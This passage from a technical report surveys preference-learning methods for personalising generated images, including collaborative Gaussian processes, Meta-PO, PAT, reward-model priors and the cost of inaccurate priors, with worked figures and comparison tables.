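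Eyring and colleagues had more success optimising for generic reward models, perhaps because SD-Turbo's images had more room for improvement than Flux 2's, which were already good. They also combined four reward models and kept the noise close to normal, whereas a new prompt can change the whole style of a picture.

Personalisation helped a little. Images optimised for another participant scored 22 points higher than the originals, and images optimised for the person judging them scored 27 points higher still. Given one image of each kind, the person would choose the one optimised for them about 54% of the time.

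All six participants were in PAMELA's training data, where people had rated an average of 365 images each. The 27 new people took part only in the prediction test, so the study doesn't show whether someone who has rated 15 images would prefer the pictures PAMELA makes for them.

### Placing a new person among earlier users

Gaussian processes can also share information between people. Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, assume that everyone's taste is a mixture of the same few functions. If h_u(a, b) is the difference in value between images a and b for user u, then

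h_u(a, b) = c₁h₁(a, b) + c₂h₂(a, b) + … + c_D h_D(a, b).

Everyone shares the functions h₁ to h_D, and each person has their own weights c₁ to c_D. Once the program has learned the shared functions from earlier users, it only needs to find a new person's weights.

In the simplest case, earlier users fall into a few distinct groups. Suppose 60% of them prefer natural-looking faces and 40% prefer stylised ones, and the program shows the new person one of each. If people choose according to their group 80% of the time, picking the stylised face raises the chance that this person belongs to the second group from 40% to 73%. Picking the stylised face from another such pair raises it to 91%. With eight equally common groups, three answers would be enough to identify the right one if each answer ruled out half of the remaining groups.

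A related method gives each person their own function but draws all the functions from a common Gaussian process. The program learns this prior by repeatedly estimating each person's function using the current prior, then resetting the prior's mean and covariance to match the average and spread of those estimates. The estimate for a new person starts from the average taste, and the covariance describes how people tend to differ from it.

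Houlsby and colleagues compared both methods with one that learned about each user separately and another that assumed users with similar recorded characteristics have similar tastes. The table shows how often each method mispredicted new choices after about 20 comparisons from each of 100 users.

| Data | Each user separately | Shared functions | Common prior | Similar characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
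| Sushi | 18.7% | 16.3% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| Films | 21.7% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| UK election votes | 30.0% | 12.3% | 7.7% | 40.1% |

Sharing what people's choices had in common reduced errors on all three datasets. Assuming that similar people like similar things made predictions much worse than not sharing at all. That assumption worked well only on artificial data that Houlsby and colleagues generated to fit it.

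They also combined sharing with the information-gain rule for choosing questions. Each person answered 5 random comparisons and then 10 more, chosen either at random or by the rule. On the sushi data, learning about each user separately gave an error rate of 21.2% with random questions and 17.9% with the rule. With shared functions, the error rates were 17.6% and 14.4%. Using other people's answers therefore reduced errors about as much as choosing questions well, and doing both reduced them by nearly the sum of the two separate reductions.

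### Letting earlier searches suggest the next images

The experiments on sushi and films tested predictions. In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, Li, Liao and Holz (2025) tested whether earlier users' preferences can shorten a search. Their method, Meta-PO, keeps a separate Gaussian process for each earlier user. It chooses new images by adding up the improvements these models predict, giving more weight to models that rank the images seen so far in the same order as the new person's model.

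Earlier users' influence ends as the new person answers more questions. With the settings printed in the paper, it would stop completely after three rounds, though Li and colleagues may have meant it to fade over the next eight.

In the main study, 36 people adjusted 12 colour and brightness settings to give photos a look such as "warm" or "golden hour". In each round they picked the best of 25 images from a plane in the space of settings, as in Sequential Gallery. Each row of the table covers 12 people.

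| Earlier users' data | Satisfied within 15 rounds | Average rounds, if satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 9.5 |
| Same looks | 97% | 5.9 |
| Different looks | 96% | 7.4 |

The averages exclude failed searches, which were most common without earlier data, so they probably understate the benefit of that data. Data from different looks also helped, perhaps because those models had at least learned which settings ruin a photo.

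Making a photo warmer means much the same thing to most people, though, and 12 colour settings are far simpler than the latent space of a face generator. No group started from the average of earlier users' final settings. That comparison would have shown whether the separate models were necessary or a good preset would have done nearly as well.

### Correcting a reward model with comparisons

A reward model can play the same part as the earlier users. The Gaussian processes in this report have started with an average value of 0 for every image. A program can start from the reward model's scores instead:

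f(w) = α r(s(w)) + e(w).

Here e is a Gaussian process with mean 0 that represents how this person differs from average, and α converts the reward model's scores into the units of f. Only one part of Chu and Ghahramani's objective changes:

S(**f**) = −Σ ln Φ(zᵢ) + ½(**f** − α**r**)ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**f** − α**r**),

where **r** lists the scores of the images the person has seen. The penalty now applies to values that depart from the reward model's scores, not to values that depart from 0. For images unlike any the person has judged, the program relies on the reward model. Closer to the judged images, the person's answers take over.

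The table applies Wu and Gardner's exact formula to the earlier worked example, in which the person prefers image 1 to image 2, σ = 1, and the gap between them has a variance of 1.

| Gap according to the reward model | Predicted chance that image 1 wins | Estimated gap after it wins |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 72% | +1.27 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.46 |
| −1 | 28% | −0.31 |

When the reward model ranks the images the wrong way round, the person has to see the same pair twice and choose image 1 both times before the most probable gap becomes positive. If the program allows for only small differences between people and the reward model, with a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the person has to choose image 1 18 times in a row.

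Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, use a model of this kind, called PAT. They had a vision-language model label 50,000 images with 512 yes-or-no attributes, such as art style and mood, and compressed these into 50 dimensions. A network then learned to score any image on all 50. If **q**(x) lists these scores for image x, the person's reward is

(**G** + **b**)·**q**(x),

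where **G** holds weights that everyone shares and **b** holds this person's differences from them. The prior for **b** is a standard normal distribution, which makes the reward a Gaussian process with mean **G**·**q**(x) and kernel **q**(x)·**q**(x′). In other words, average taste is the prior mean, and the person's comparisons correct it.

Bai and colleagues tested PAT on real users of an image-generation site. For people with 31 to 60 past comparisons, about as many as in an avatar session, PAT predicted 77.1% of new choices correctly, compared with 69.3% when everyone had the same weights. Removing the shared part **G** only lowered accuracy to 76.4%, because the person's own answers were already enough to estimate most of their weights.

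The program then uses gradients to optimise the starting noise for the personal reward, without asking further questions. Its images won 63% of comparisons with the ordinary generator's. Some of that advantage could come from better general quality, because images PAMELA had optimised for somebody else also beat the originals.

PAT learns from comparisons the person has already made and doesn't choose new ones. Meta-PO chooses its questions but searches only a handful of photo settings. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) builds a prior from old comparisons and uses Thompson sampling to decide what to try next, though it assumes new feedback is numerical. An avatar program could start from PAT's prior and use EUBO to choose each pair.

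It would still have to guard against reward hacking. An acquisition function favors images with high estimated values, so it will find ones that the reward model overrates. The person can reject them, but each rejection uses up a question. A kernel on image features such as PAT's makes each rejection more useful, because rejecting one over-saturated face can lower the estimates for over-saturated faces in general.

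### When a wrong prior costs more than it saves

Counting bits shows how accurate a prior has to be. As calculated earlier, knowing which half of each number's range contains its best level saves one ideal question per number. But earlier users' choices may point to the wrong half. If the program gives the suggested half a probability of 90%, finding the correct half takes an average of about 0.15 ideal questions if the suggestion is right and 3.3 if it is wrong.

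The prior therefore saves questions only if its suggestions are right for more than 73% of the numbers. If they are right 60% of the time, the search takes about 1.4 questions per number, which is more than it would take without a prior. This happens because the program gives the suggested half too high a probability. If it used 60% instead, it would still save a few questions.

A program can hedge by giving equal weight to two possibilities: that the person resembles earlier users, and that nothing is known about the person's preferences. In an ideal search, this keeps nearly all of the savings when the resemblance is good, and adds at most one question to the whole session when there is none. Treating α as unknown has a similar effect, because a few unexpected answers can then reduce the weight the program gives the reward model for every image at once.

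How much to trust other people's taste also depends on what the person is looking for. Many people would probably agree on a good avatar for a lawyer. But someone recreating their childhood street may want flat light and an ugly fence, and a reward model would steer the search away from both. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) argue more generally that a reward model's scores capture only part of what a person wants, and that optimising them can widen the gap between the scores and what the person wants.
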